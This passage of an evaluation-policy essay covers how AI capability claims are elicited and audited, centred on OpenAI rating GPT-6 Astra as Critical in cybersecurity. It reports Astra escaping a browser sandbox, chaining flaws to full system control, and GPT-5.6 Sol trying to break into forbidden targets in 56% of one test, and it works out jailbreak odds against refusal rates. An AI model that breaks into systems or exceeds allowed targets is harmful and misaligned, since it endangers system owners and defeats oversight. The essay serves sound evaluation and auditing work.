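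The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. In its safety chapter, which covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer can therefore use a simpler test if it settles the question, but can't treat an inconclusive result as evidence of safety.

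The code's standard for elicitation is close to OpenAI's. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and that match what potential attackers could do and how people are expected to use the model. For example, testers can change the scaffold, tools, prompts and amount of computation, or train the model further. The right amount of elicitation depends on the attacker.

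The Future of Life Institute also looked at what companies report about their elicitation. It found flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 results in tests related to weapons of mass destruction. Five attempts may be too few to rule out misuse, because an attacker could make many more.

NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, is a set of voluntary practices for running benchmarks, so its purpose differs from that of the company frameworks. Its international counterpart, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover agent evaluations and refers testers to the NIST draft and METR's protocol for advice on agent reliability, scaffold design and setting up the test environment. A developer who followed this advice closely would still have to decide which result would be dangerous.

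### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's threshold for Critical cybersecurity capability. It based this on preliminary tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. OpenAI immediately introduced stricter security controls, began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work with the model that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

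OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra was dangerous. Once the results were strong enough, it needed evidence that the model was below the threshold to justify carrying on as before, and it had none. Requiring this evidence is sensible because tests usually underestimate what a model can do. The response was also milder than the framework's rule for a confirmed Critical model, which is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

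On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first Critical model.

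That decision needed positive evidence, and some of OpenAI's evidence was much more relevant than the rest. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. The Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws, so even a perfect score couldn't show that Astra had reached it. OpenAI also suspected contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Astra exploited these flaws to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens.

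Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws during this test. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer after the browser opened a file. On a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. These results match the wording of the threshold much better.

OpenAI didn't report how many attempts the experts' exploits took, what they cost or how much the experts guided the model. The number of attempts and the cost hardly matter for a claim that something is possible, because a working exploit proves it regardless of either. Guidance matters more because the threshold excludes human help. It is also harder to verify from the published examples that the model can break into "many" systems than that it can break into one. OpenAI based its conclusion on all its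 evidence together, including private benchmarks.

The published results came from a version of Astra with fewer restrictions, meant for cyber defence, not from the default product, so OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". The rating describes the model's ability and doesn't mean that every customer can use that ability.

### Questions for an auditor

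Someone checking a claim can ask these questions in order. Each comes with a sign that the answer is missing.

1. What is the claim for? If it uses "can" without a success rate, the reader can't tell whether the agent succeeded once or nearly always succeeds.
2. Which model did the testers use, and when? Be suspicious of a family name without a version number, or of results from a version that customers can't get.
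3. What kind of work was it, and whose speed sets the hours? "12-hour tasks" with no description of the work answers neither question. If most of the task lengths are round numbers, they are probably estimates.
4. What counted as solved? Look for a score higher than the share of sound tasks in the benchmark, or for a benchmark whose developers never tried an agent that does nothing.
5. How often did the agent solve the hardest task? A report that names one impressive task and then gives only an average over the whole benchmark doesn't answer this.
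6. How many attempts did the agent get, and who chose among the results? "Up to", "best of" and "solved at least once" all suggest more than one. The question also applies to safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. If each new try had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten tries would succeed 59% of the time.
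7. What was the budget for each attempt? The report should separate wrong answers from attempts that ran out of tokens, and give the cost of the failures as well as the successes.
8. Which scaffold and safeguards did the testers use? The commonest warning sign is a comparison between scores from different scaffolds, as in many reports of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result.
9. Could the model have seen or found the answer? A near-perfect score on tasks older than the model needs a comparison with new ones.
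10. How many tasks and attempts were there? A percentage without counts is a bad sign, and a success rate of 33.3% or 66.7% on one task may mean only three attempts. Zeros need counts most of all. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to break into forbidden targets in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time. With 20 independent trials, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. With 300, the limit would be 1%.
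11. If the claim is that the model can't do something, how hard did the testers try? "We found no evidence" is a weak claim unless they describe the elicitation.

An auditor with little time can start with the questions that matter most for the purpose. For a claim of possibility, these are the questions about grading and contamination (4 and 9). A firm that wants to rely on an agent should first ask about the kind of work, the success rate and the scaffold (3, 5 and 8).

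### When policy needs one number

Developers can object that nobody can afford to test every combination of settings, and that a law or safety policy needs a single threshold.

Stating the settings takes much less work than testing all of them, so the objection about cost is only partly right. The tester has already chosen the model, budget, scaffold and number of attempts, and only has to write them down. Fresh tasks, extra attempts and better elicitation do cost money. A developer who can't afford them can still publish a complete claim by stating that nobody checked for contamination, or that the elicitation took one afternoon. Readers can then decide how much to trust the result.

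Policymakers' need for a single number is harder to dismiss. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always 25%, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

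Perplexity is attractive as a standard because it needs no grader, scaffold or repeated attempts. But it depends on the text chosen and how the software divides it into tokens, and a model can score well on text that was in its training data. It also doesn't measure what a model can do as part of an agent. Astra's perplexity on a fixed text would be the same with either of the scaffolds that gave it such different scores on ARC-AGI-3. The other evaluations that OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity still need their settings stated.

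A better compromise is to publish one headline number with its settings and a curve. The invented agent's headline could be "4.5 hours at 50% success, with one attempt, a $50 limit and scaffold A". The same fitted curve gives about 1.6 hours at 80%, which a more cautious reader can use instead. The tester can also draw a second curve, showing how success depends on the budget, from the finished attempts without paying for new ones.

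A regulator could write the settings into the rule, so that every developer's number meant the same thing. Developers would then have a reason to train for exactly those tasks and settings, so the regulator would need to replace the tasks regularly and sometimes test with other scaffolds. If the number is supposed to rule out a danger, the threshold has to be well below the dangerous level, because attackers won't keep to the regulator's budget.

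Some settings may be too sensitive to publish, such as the scaffold that helped a model break into a network. OpenAI allows itself to redact or summarise its disclosures, for example to protect intellectual property. In such cases, an independent reviewer could read the full record privately and publish a list of the auditor's questions that the developer had answered.
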